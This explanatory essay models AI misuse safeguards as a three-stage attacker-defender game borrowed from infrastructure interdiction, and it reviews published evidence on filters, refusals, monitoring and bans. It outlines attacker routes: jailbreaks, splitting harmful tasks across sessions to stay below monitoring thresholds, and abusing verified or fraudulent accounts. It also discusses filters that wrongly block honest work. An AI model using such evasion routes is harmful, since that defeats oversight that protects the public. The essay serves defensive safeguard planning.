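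Because the developer chooses after seeing the attack, it patches against a single-session attack and sweeps accounts against a split task or a verified account. The attacker knows this in advance. If the developer has bought nothing, the attack's chance of success after the response is 0.16 for a single session, 0.27 for a split task and 0.10 for a verified account. The split task is now the most dangerous route, although it was less dangerous than a single session before the response.

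Monitoring is now the best first purchase, reducing the worst case to 0.144. Refusals, the best choice without a response, leave it at 0.216, 50 percent higher. Without a response, monitoring was the worst of the four single purchases because it did little about single-session attacks. Now the patch handles those attacks, and monitoring can deal with the split tasks that neither response does much to stop.

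With two units to spend, the filter is also no longer in the best pair, which is now refusals and monitoring at 0.072, ahead of the filter and monitoring at 0.081. The filter and the patch are substitutes, since both mainly stop single-session attacks. A developer should therefore spend its budget in advance on the safeguard that will be hardest to repair later, which may not be the one that is weakest today.

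This result depends on how fast the patch arrives. If it came later and cut single-session success by 40 percent instead of 60, account controls would be the best first purchase. If it cut success by only 10 percent, refusals would be best again. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer can correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one of their simulations, that was fast enough, because risk took three months to cross the limit after someone found a jailbreak that worked on everything. They warn that a month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

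The example also lets the developer use both responses whatever it has bought. This is optimistic, because staff can't patch or ban what they haven't noticed. In the full model, the available responses depend on the plan, and the developer might need monitoring to respond at all. If it did, the worst case would still be 0.144 with monitoring, but 0.24 with refusals. A two-stage model would miss this benefit of monitoring.

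### Where the translation is loose

A power line is either cut or not, but an attacker whose prompt fails can usually try another. If each try had a 6.3 percent chance of success and the tries were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 48 percent of the time. The probabilities in a route model therefore have to cover whole campaigns, including all the retries an attacker can make before giving up or running out of accounts.

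Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring safeguards in time. They propose paying testers to get past the safeguards and recording how many harmful requests each tester fulfils in a given number of hours. A separate test estimates how much time a ban would add. The developer then compares the delay with how long real attackers would persist. This is closer to how people get past safeguards. But their model assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, so it leaves out the switch from one openly harmful request to many harmless-looking ones. The route model includes that switch but not the time attackers spend. A developer would need both models, and could perhaps use the time measurements to estimate what share of campaigns on each route succeed before the attacker gives up.

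The number of campaigns may also change. Clymer and colleagues hold it fixed, so halving the chance of success halves the expected damage. In Varshney and Wu's basic model, attackers put in less effort when the return is lower, and halving the best route's return cuts the damage to a quarter. The best plan for a given budget is the same under both assumptions, provided that attackers always concentrate on their best route. How large the budget should be depends on which assumption is used.

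Attackers may not concentrate in that way. *Interdiction of a Markovian Evader* (2010) models an evader who chooses paths according to probabilities instead of always taking the best one. If misusers in the example spread themselves evenly over the three routes whatever the developer did, the best first safeguard to add would be account controls, which reduce average success to about 18 percent, compared with 21 percent for refusals. The filter and monitoring would remain the best pair. Even an attacker who calculates carefully may not choose the route with the highest product of value and probability. Varshney and Wu tested a version in which each target offers a limited number of opportunities, so extra effort brings diminishing returns. In 13 of 25 settings, the attacker preferred a route with a lower product.

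The list of routes is a more serious weakness, because it will never be complete. Attackers can also combine methods, such as by splitting a task across several stolen accounts, and each combination needs its own entry in the model because the safeguards may work differently against it. Adding a route can raise a plan's worst-case value but never lower it, so caution about the listed routes doesn't make up for the missing ones. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a harmful task that is especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with others of the same type, though the developer would need evidence or expert judgement to support this inference.

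The model also assumes that each route causes either its full harm or none. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an AI agent working through a split task often does some harm, such as stealing passwords, before the last step. A safeguard that stopped the final request would count as a complete success in the model, even though the agent had already stolen the passwords.

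The game ends with the developer's response, but real attackers can move again. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into its own models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A round of bans that halves an attacker's success this week may achieve much less over a month, and a planner who uses this week's figure in the third stage will spend too little on account controls in the first.

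## How the game is solved

Comparing all the plans by hand is practical for the safeguard example, but larger problems need software. The usual software for budget problems, an integer-programming solver, can't accept the three-stage formula as it stands, because it chooses all the decisions to minimize or maximize a single quantity, subject to a set of rules. If a planner used it to minimize damage over the defences, the attack and the response at once, it would return a harmless attack.

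The attacker's choice therefore has to be written as a rule that x must be the most damaging attack available against w. Checking this rule for even one plan requires solving a second optimization problem, which contains a third. In their 2014 tutorial, Alderson and colleagues reported that no standard software existed for problems of this form. Researchers instead rewrite them as one or more problems that an ordinary solver can handle.

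### Merging the attacker with the operator

One way to remove a stage is linear-programming duality. A linear program is an optimization problem with continuous quantities, such as barrels of fuel, whose costs and limits are all weighted sums of those quantities. If a linear program has a best solution, it also has a dual, a second linear program with the same best value that minimizes if the first maximizes, and vice versa. The best-known pair comes from the railway problem of Harris and Ross, in which the greatest flow that a network can carry equals the capacity of its smallest cut.

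Suppose an operator wants to send as much fuel as possible through a network, and an attacker wants to make that maximum as small as possible. The planner can replace the operator's problem, finding the greatest flow, with its dual, finding the smallest cut. Both problems are then minimizations, so the planner can combine them into a single problem of choosing a cut, and which of its pipes to break, so that as little capacity as possible is left.

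The two small fuel networks described earlier show that this works. In the first, one cut consists of pipes with capacities of 10 and 8, and the other of pipes with capacities of 7 and 3. Breaking the largest pipe in a cut leaves 8 units of capacity in the first cut or 3 in the second, so an attacker who can break one pipe breaks the pipe of 7. In the second network, one cut is a single pipe of 11 and the other is two pipes of 5. Breaking the largest pipe leaves 0 or 5, so the attacker breaks the pipe of 11, even though it isn't in the smallest cut. In both networks, one search over cuts finds the right pipe without recalculating the flow after each possible break.

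The same method works when the operator is minimizing a cost. The dual of the operator's problem is then a maximization, and the attacker is already maximizing, so

min over w, max over x, min over y

becomes

min over w, max over x and u

where u stands for the variables of the dual. For any fixed plan w, an ordinary solver can now calculate the worst-case value in one step. The outer choice of w still remains, but specialised solvers exist for problems with two nested stages.

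For the safeguard game without a response, duality removes the nesting completely. The developer lengthens the links of a network, and the attacker takes the shortest path through it. The dual of the shortest-path problem gives each point a number, with 0 at the attacker's starting point. The number may not rise along any link by more than that link's length. The highest number the destination can have is then the length of the shortest path. The developer can therefore choose the upgrades and the numbers together in a single maximization, which an ordinary solver can handle. Israeli and Wood published this form in 2002, and *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) still builds on it.

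Duality requires the last stage to be a linear program, which a developer may not be able to ensure. Alderson and colleagues point out that planners can't use duality when the operator has to make yes-or-no decisions. Whether a safety team writes a patch this week is such a decision, unlike a grid operator's choice to raise a generator's output by 3 percent. If the team has to decide which of several patches fit into the week, the third stage is a packing problem and has to be solved with one of the methods below.

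### Planning against the attacks found so far

If a planner could list every attack, the game would become an ordinary minimization problem. The planner would let z stand for the worst damage, require z to be at least as large as the damage from each attack, and minimize z. The safeguard example would need only three such conditions, one for each route. But the 69-line power grid has 864,501 possible four-line attacks, and each would need its own condition and its own set of operator decisions.

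Most of those conditions would make no difference, because most attacks do much less damage than the worst one. Decomposition saves work by finding the important attacks as it goes. The planner solves a master problem to find the best plan against the attacks found so far, then solves a subproblem to find the most damaging attack on that plan. The planner adds this attack to the list and solves the master problem again.

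The master problem includes only the attacks found so far, so its value is a lower bound on the worst-case value of any plan. The subproblem gives the true worst-case value of one plan. The best plan must be at least as good, so the lowest such value computed so far is an upper bound on the best plan's worst-case value. When the two bounds meet, the plan that gave the upper bound is the best one.

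Here is the procedure for the safeguard example, with two units to spend and no response stage:

| Round | Plan tested | Attacker's best route | Upper bound | Best pair against the routes found so far | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Route 1 (one session) | 0.40 | Filter and refusals | 0.05 |
| 2 | Filter and refusals | Route 2 (split task) | 0.24 | Filter and monitoring | 0.09 |
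| 3 | Filter and monitoring | Route 3 (verified account) | 0.12 | Filter and monitoring | 0.12 |

In the first round, the only known attack is the single-session one. The best defence against it is the filter and refusals, which appear to reduce the chance of success to 0.05. The subproblem then shows that an attacker who splits the task would succeed with probability 0.24. With both routes on the list, the solution to the master problem changes to the filter and monitoring, with a value of 0.09. The verified-account route raises that to 0.12, but no other pair does better against all three routes, so the procedure stops.

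The procedure saves little work in such a small example because it ends up finding every route. It saves more when there are many more attacks than the planner needs to consider. Alderson and colleagues applied decomposition to the bridges of Königsberg, with an attacker who could destroy two bridges. To choose one bridge to protect, they solved 3 attacker problems, where they would otherwise have had to test 7 defence plans. The figures were 5 against 21 for two protected bridges, 7 against 35 for three and 12 against 35 for four. The ranges, 3 to 12 against 7 to 35, were the same for an attacker who could destroy three bridges. All these results took less than 20 minutes on a laptop.

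The loop has to end because there are finitely many attacks, and the master problem already accounts for every attack on its list. A planner can also stop early. After the second round of the example, the developer knows that the best pair has a worst-case value between 0.09 and 0.24. Alderson and colleagues stopped when their bounds were within 1 percent of each other.

*An Exact Algorithm for the Max-Min Covering Location Blocker Problem* (2026) uses the same kind of loop, but with a target instead of a budget. It tests whether the opponent can still exceed the target and, if so, adds a condition. This version would suit a developer that has set a limit on risk and wants to find the smallest budget that meets it. If the limit in the example were 0.15, the developer would need two units, because the best single upgrade leaves the risk at 0.24.

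Developers already do something similar when they hire people to attack a model, fix what those people find and hire them again. But a solver for the subproblem can prove that no listed route is worse than the one it returns, while human testers or an automated search can only report the worst attack they found. The lower bound still holds because every attack they report is real, but they can't supply an upper bound because they may have missed a more damaging attack. Even OpenAI's very large search for universal jailbreaks has this limitation. When the subproblem has no guarantee, Alderson and colleagues recommend stopping after a fixed number of rounds, which leaves the planner with a plan but no proof of how close it is to the best one.

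### Giving each attack its own response

When the defender can respond after an attack, the master problem must include a separate response for each attack on its list, because the response depends on the attack. In the safeguard example, the developer would patch after a single-session attack but sweep accounts after either of the others. Each new attack therefore adds a set of decisions as well as a condition. The method is called column-and-constraint generation because decisions are columns in a solver's table of numbers and conditions are constraints.

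Benders decomposition, the older alternative, sends less information back to the master problem. *A Novel Approach in Strategic Planning of Power Networks Against Physical Attacks* (2019) explains that it builds up the master problem from the dual of the subproblem, whose values show how the damage would change if the plan changed slightly. Column-and-constraint generation passes on the responses themselves, so it doesn't need a last stage smooth enough to have such values. Its master problem grows faster, but the 2019 paper reports that it generally performs better. *Solving Two-stage Robust Optimization Problems by A Constraint-and-Column Generation Method* reports that it was about ten times as fast as Benders-style methods in a test on placing warehouses and transporting goods.

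In *Optimal power grid protection through a defender–attacker–defender model*, Yuan, Zhao and Zeng (2014) applied this method to the three-stage game on a standard test grid and found the best plans much faster than the existing exact algorithm did. They also confirmed a lesson from the 69-line grid, that the worst attack on the undefended system doesn't, in general, lead to the best protection plan.

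The two methods can work together. In their 2011 paper, Alderson and colleagues gave the master problem a separate traffic pattern for each attack and used Benders decomposition inside the subproblem. In the subproblem, each traffic pattern already found limits the damage an attack can do, because travelers could still use that pattern. This works because the model treats a destroyed bridge as an extremely slow one. If an attack removed the bridge from the model, a traffic pattern calculated for one attack might be impossible after another and would no longer provide a limit.

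### Skipping plans that can't help

Implicit enumeration searches all the plans without testing most of them. It relies on defences that make a component invulnerable. If a plan protects none of the targets in the current worst attack, the attacker can carry out the same attack and do the same damage. Any better plan must therefore protect at least one of those targets.

In Königsberg, the worst two-bridge attack on the undefended city is on c and d, so a city that wants to improve its worst case must protect one of them. The planner tries protecting each one, finds the new worst attack, and again considers only the bridges in that attack. Finding the best two bridges to protect this way requires solving at most seven attacker problems (one for the undefended city, two after the first choice and four after the second), compared with 21 for testing every pair.

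The advantage grows quickly with system size. In the 69-line grid, where the attacker cuts four lines, only four choices can help at each step. To choose eight lines to protect, the planner therefore solves at most 87,381 attacker problems instead of more than eight billion. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) lists a branching method of this general type among those researchers have used for power systems.

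This observation helps less with AI safeguards because one safeguard can affect many routes. In the example, all four upgrades make the single-session route harder to some extent, so knowing that this is the worst route doesn't rule out any of them. The method would work better if each upgrade closed a few routes and didn't affect the others.

### Fortification cuts and a map of New Jersey

Leitner, Ljubić and colleagues (2021), in *An Exact Method for Fortification Games*, found a way to keep the master problem small. Their master problem contains the defences and a single number for the damage, with no copies of the response. For each attack found, it gets one inequality, called a fortification cut:

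damage ≥ (damage from the attack with nothing protected) − (a credit for each target of the attack that the plan protects)

Suppose an attack obstructs two roads, adding 10 kilometres to any trip that uses either one, and the best remaining trip is 30 kilometres long. The credit for protecting each road is 10, because protecting it can't shorten the trip by more than the obstruction adds. A plan that protects neither road therefore has a worst case of at least 30 kilometres, and a plan that protects only one has a worst case of at least 20. If the planner already knows that every plan has a worst case of at least 22, the credit shrinks to 8 and the inequality excludes more plans.

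Leitner and colleagues also save time in the subproblem. Any attack that does more damage than the master problem predicted shows that the prediction was too low, so their program often doesn't need to find the worst attack. It first tries a quick method that adds targets one at a time, and runs the slow exact search only if the quick method finds no such attack.

The approach was tested on road maps. The defender protects a few one-way road links, the attacker obstructs a few others, and the defender then takes the shortest route between two points. Each map had 54 test problems, each with a time limit of four hours on a single processor thread.

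| Map | Road links | Average time, 3 links protected and 3 attacked | Average time, 7 protected and 5 attacked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 39,377 | 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 54 of 54 |
| Rhode Island | 192,084 | 1.5 minutes | 26 minutes | 54 of 54 |
| New Jersey | 1,202,458 | 14 minutes | 2.8 hours | 51 of 54 |

The method solved 159 of the 162 problems, compared with 156 for the best earlier method, which Lozano and Smith published in 2017. It was also usually faster, but not in the hardest group. With seven links protected and five attacked in New Jersey, the older method solved eight of nine problems and the new one solved seven.

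A second test used a packing problem, in which the defender fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items the attacker has left available. In one set of 100 problems with only 35 to 55 items each, the program failed to solve five of them within an hour. A game with a few dozen items can be harder than one with a million roads, partly because the last stage is harder to solve. A computer can find a shortest route very quickly even on a large map, but no known method packs a bag optimally in a reasonable time in every case.

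### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory explains why the last stage matters so much. It sorts problems by how the work of solving them grows with their size. One of its main classes, NP, contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. For example, it may be hard to find out whether a salesman can visit 50 cities in under 5,000 kilometres, but it is easy to check a suitable route by adding up the distances.

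A developer might similarly ask whether any plan within its budget keeps the attacker's chance of success below 15 percent. If there is no response stage and the routes form a network, this question is in NP, because a computer can check a given plan by finding the shortest path and checking its length. Finding the plan can still be hard, and such problems are usually NP-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem in NP.

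A power-grid protection plan is harder to check, because the checker must confirm that every possible attack leaves the losses below the limit. The question is whether there is a plan such that, for every attack, the losses stay low. This puts the problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes in which NP is the first level. If the best response is also hard to find, the question becomes whether there is a plan such that, for every attack, there is a good response, which is on the third level.

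In *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) classified several well-known games by their level in the hierarchy. Protecting a shortest path, a maximum flow or a power grid is complete for the second level, which means these games are as hard as any problem there. The packing game is complete for the third level, even if every item takes the same resources to protect and the same resources to attack. A game in which the defender vaccinates parts of a network, an attacker releases a virus, and the defender then quarantines other parts is also complete for the third level. If the levels really are different, as most theorists assume, nobody can rewrite any of these games as a single ordinary integer program of reasonable size. Methods that add conditions as they go are a response to this obstacle.

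Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026) generalised this result in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, proving that the pattern holds for at least 26 classic problems, including packing, scheduling and the travelling salesman. Each extra move, by either side, takes the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves is unlimited, the game is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains the whole hierarchy. A planner could add stages to model attackers who keep coming back after each ban, but the model would take longer to solve.

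Settling for a nearly optimal plan doesn't generally avoid the difficulty. According to *Randomized Max-Vertex-Coverage Interdiction under Matroid Constraints* (2026), there is still no general method for finding solutions of guaranteed quality when the last player's problem is this hard. Most successful models have a last stage that is easy to solve or rewrite.

All these results concern how the work can grow in the worst case, so a particular problem may still be solvable. Researchers could usually solve the New Jersey map problem, for example, even though it is very large.

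### Twenty safeguards, a million plans

A developer's problem is probably much smaller than one on a road map, so the planner could test every combination of plan, route and response instead of using duality and decomposition. Twenty yes-or-no decisions about safeguards make 1,048,576 possible plans. Suppose the planner has listed 1,000 attack routes and ten possible responses. For each plan and route, a computer needs up to 20 multiplications to apply the upgrades and ten more to try the responses. That is about 31 billion multiplications, which would take half a minute at a billion a second.

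The short run time also makes it practical to test how much the answer depends on uncertain numbers. *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies* notes the drawback that planners must rerun three-stage models whenever a budget or the demand for power changes. For a developer with twenty decisions, a thousand runs with different estimates would take less than nine hours and would show which safeguards belong in the best plan under most of those estimates.

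Checking every combination of forty yes-or-no decisions would take more than a million times as long as for twenty, which is over a year on the same computer. A developer would need the methods in this section if it had that many choices, or if it described the routes as a network with too many paths to list.

Estimating the inputs is therefore usually harder than computing the solution. With twenty upgrades and 1,000 routes, the model needs 20,000 multipliers, one for how much each upgrade reduces the chance of success on each route. Many would equal 1 because the upgrade has no effect on that route, but somebody has to measure or estimate the others.

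## What each safeguard costs and what it stops

Developers have published some of the numbers needed to model the game, mostly about filters. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic's descriptions of its own products.

### Filters

An early pair of input and output filters for Claude increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

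Newer filters use much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange using the model's internal signals. If the score is high, a second classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether it is blocked. For a month, the filter scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the filter as a whole would have refused 0.05 percent of queries.

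To test each design, the group offered rewards for finding a single method that worked on eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Filter | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real queries refused |
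|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair: separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model, if the older pair added about as much as the filters of 2025 did. This inference is rough because the two papers tested different set-ups, but a developer who planned with the 2025 figure would badly overestimate the cost of a filter.

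The protection also seems to have improved. High-risk vulnerabilities per attempt fell to 27 percent of the older pair's rate, close to the 0.25 multiplier used for a filter upgrade on the single-session route in the invented example. But the evidence is thin. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions, rewards and guarded model between some of the tests.

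The game requires the chance that a whole campaign succeeds, which is harder to estimate from these data. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest filter and found one high-risk vulnerability. At that rate, someone who worked on it full time for two weeks, the minimum that Clymer and colleagues count as a serious attempt, would have about a 4.5 percent chance of finding one. Because this estimate is based on a single discovery, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 23 percent. Both the estimate and the interval assume that real attackers search as well as these testers did.

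An attacker who gets past a filter may get worse help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that scatter the request in fragments and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 percent on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under the other. A planner who counts every bypass as a full success will therefore overstate the damage from attacks like these, although attackers may find disguises that degrade the answers less.

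For cybersecurity, the most precise public figure concerns a single technique. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In the game, that is a multiplier below 0.01 for this attack route only.

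Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a broader test. Fable 5.1's filter reached the top of the scale on a set of harmful cybersecurity requests, so the test can't show further improvement. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. The attacker still gets an answer, so in the game this filter is better described as reducing the damage from a successful attack than as reducing the chance of one.

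Governments have tested these safeguards too, but the public has mostly seen only overall conclusions. Anthropic reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak. It also reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation consider the safeguards extraordinarily strong. A planner can't convert either statement into a bypass probability without knowing how many narrower attacks worked and how long they took to find.

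### A hundred honest requests for each harmful one

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Among 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, or roughly 105 for each harmful one it catches.

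In general, the number of honest requests flagged for each harmful request caught is

(1 − h) × a / (h × c)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, a is the share of honest requests that the filter flags, and c is the share of harmful requests that it catches. Raising c to 100 percent would reduce the 105 only to 100. Halving a would reduce it to 53. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the filter would flag only about one honest request for each harmful one.

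Whether 105 is too many depends on the harm. If each wrongly flagged request costs $1 in lost time and goodwill, the filter is worth having only if stopping a harmful request prevents more than $105 of expected damage. That is probably true of requests for help with a biological weapon but not of requests for a spam email.

Cunningham and colleagues' newest filter refused 50 of every 100,000 queries. That figure includes correct refusals, so the filter wrongly refused at most 50 in 100,000. If only one query in 100,000 was harmful, at least 49 of the 50 refusals were mistakes. The share of harmful queries isn't public, and developers may not know it either, since they can't count the harmful queries they fail to recognise.

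A low refusal rate per request can still interrupt many people. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the share of honest sessions that finish without a block. If a programmer's AI agent sends 200 requests in a session, and each independently has a 0.05 percent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 9.5 percent.

In practice, mistaken blocks are likely to affect the same people repeatedly. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Biologists could hardly use the model for work, though a historian might never have noticed. Anthropic chose this because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules used to train the classifier, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier,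 which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a wider safety margin catches more of the dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A planner should therefore weigh the misuse that a stricter filter stops against the harmless requests it blocks, as with any other safeguard.

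A fall in the number of blocks can also mislead. Blocks can fall because a safeguard has become more accurate, which spares honest users without helping attackers, or because its rules are looser, which can make an attack route easier. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's. That figure combines better accuracy with a looser rule that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards restricted.

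### Why a bridge is different

The rarer attackers are, the more legitimate users a filter inconveniences for each attacker it stops. Hardening a bridge doesn't inconvenience ordinary travelers, and the concrete costs the same whether one traveler in a thousand is a saboteur or one in a billion. Among the infrastructure examples, the closest parallel to a filter is the surprise roadblock near Yuma, which also delays ordinary drivers.

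This burden doesn't depend on which route the attacker takes, so the game can account for it with just the limit on blocked honest requests that every allowed plan must meet. If that limit ruled out the filter in the invented example, the best pair would change from the filter and monitoring to refusals and account controls, and the worst case would rise from 0.12 to 0.168.

Alternatively, the planner can put both concerns into one score, as Pfister and colleagues do:

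(1 − λ) × security + λ × usefulness

Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to honest users. A filter that blocks everything scores perfectly on security and zero on usefulness. Experiments can measure security and usefulness, but they can't determine what λ should be. If the developer responds to an attack by tightening a filter, that response needs a similar penalty.

### Refusals

The cost of refusal training is hard to separate from that of the rest of a model's training, and no developer appears to publish it. Developers do publish tests of the results. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with harmful requests, both singly and in longer conversations, and with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The model rarely refused the harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did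 about as well as Mythos 5. Adding the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website improved the results for both kinds of harmful request.

A developer can't assume that a new model will refuse harmful requests as reliably as the last one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 kept its high rate of harmless answers to single harmful requests while rarely refusing harmless ones, but the more capable Mythos 5.1 answered harmful requests harmlessly somewhat less often. The developer has to repeat, test and pay for refusal training with each new model, whereas concrete protecting a bridge stays in place when the city buys new trains.

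Scores on a fixed set of harmful questions are also a poor measure of how well a safeguard stops attackers who revise their wording. Pfister and colleagues warn that model providers easily block many of the attacks in public test sets, which makes defences look stronger than they are. They collected 279,000 attacks through a game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The players adapt as they go, and it is easy to check whether the chatbot has revealed the password. But getting a password out of a chatbot is a different task from getting useful help with a weapon. Pfister and colleagues work for Lakera, which sells AI security.

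Defences built into the model, such as standing instructions to be careful, can make answers worse without producing a refusal. A developer that counted only refusals would miss this loss of quality. One way to detect it is to compare the length of answers with and without the defence.

Training also can't give a model facts it has no way to check. Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The espionage group that posed as a security firm relied on such a claim.

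### Monitoring and bans

If people reviewed every flag from the filter described above, they would read about 10,100 requests for every 10 million sent. At five minutes each, that is more than 800 hours of work to find 95 harmful requests.

Attackers are easier to tell from honest users when monitoring looks at whole accounts. Suppose it alerts a reviewer only when an account collects three flags. An honest user who sends 100 requests, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong flag, has about a 10 percent chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.015 percent chance of three. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests would almost certainly reach three. The 0.015 percent figure assumes that wrong flags are independent. They won't be for a virologist, whose chance of reaching three is therefore higher. An attacker may also stay below three flags by splitting a task into harmless-looking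 pieces that the filter doesn't recognise.

Nobody appears to have published the share of real misuse that monitoring catches. Threat reports describe campaigns that developers eventually found, so they can't be used to estimate how many went unnoticed. Enforcement counts also cover only detected cases. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Fingerprints identify known material directly, but there are none to match against a request for help with a cyberattack.

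The number of banned accounts is hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. The last increase is nearly eightfold, but it could reflect more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts. Anthropic also bans accounts for signing up from an unsupported location, which need not involve misuse. Thousands of bans may affect only one company, as with Alibaba's fraudulent accounts.

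In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of appeals but less than 0.4 percent of bans. The share of bans that were wrong is probably higher than 0.4 percent, because some wrongly banned users never appeal, and lower than 11 percent, because users with a good case are more likely to appeal. If each appeal took ten minutes to review, all 398,000 would take about 66,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 60 people for six months.

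### One model, two sets of safeguards

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic again released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as available to everyone, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Both versions cost the same. Axios reports that OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with unrestricted access for vetted security researchers and for government and corporate partners.

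For the vetted organisations, Anthropic is relying on account controls in place of some of its filtering, because the two safeguards use different information. A company that hires someone to test its defences wants that person to try to break in, so the tester and a criminal may send the same requests. Even a more expensive filter would examine only the request. Anthropic said of Fable 5 that the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they have permission, and it expected to block such work until it could better limit access to trustworthy users.

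The rarity of harmful requests is another reason for this arrangement. Suppose vetting reduced their share from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. The filter described earlier would then flag more than 10,000 honest requests for each harmful one it caught. The real ratio would be even higher, because security professionals' everyday work resembles what the filter is meant to stop.

But the share of harmful requests among vetted users isn't fixed. Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. Opus 5 did so in 131, and flagged cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.1 go to the even older Opus 4.8. An attacker who can steal a Mythos account therefore gains much more than one who signs up for Fable. In the game, loosening the filter for verified accounts makes that route easier, and the stronger model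 increases the damage if the attack succeeds. Doubling the damage from abuse of a verified account in the invented example made account controls the best first purchase.

The safeguards also burden applicants, who have to complete an application and wait. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, using the model requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring by default, though some customers can avoid this. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, which left out defenders elsewhere. Members of the cybersecurity programme get reduced safeguards for work on systems they have permission to protect.

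Comparing Fable's scores with Mythos's gives a rough measure of how much Fable's safeguards reduce its usefulness to honest users. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3. The previous generation's scores on that test had a standard error of at least 3.5 points, so the difference may be noise. On a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9. Most of the loss is in cybersecurity and biology, and these averages don't show it. A security team without Mythos access may lose nearly all of the newer model's advantage in its own field.

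### Filling in the numbers

A developer that tried to solve the game today would find its inputs in very different states:

| Input | State of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| Computing cost of filters | Measured, mostly relative to older filters |
| Honest requests that filters refuse | Total refusals measured; the mistaken share is a guess |
| Effect of a filter on single-session attacks | Measured, but with very few successful attacks |
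| Effect of refusals on each route | Measured on test requests; a guess for attackers who adapt |
| Effect of monitoring on split tasks | A guess |
| Effect of account controls on abused accounts | Bans and appeals counted; the effect on attackers is a guess |
| Cost of vetting, and how often vetted accounts are misused | Apparently private |
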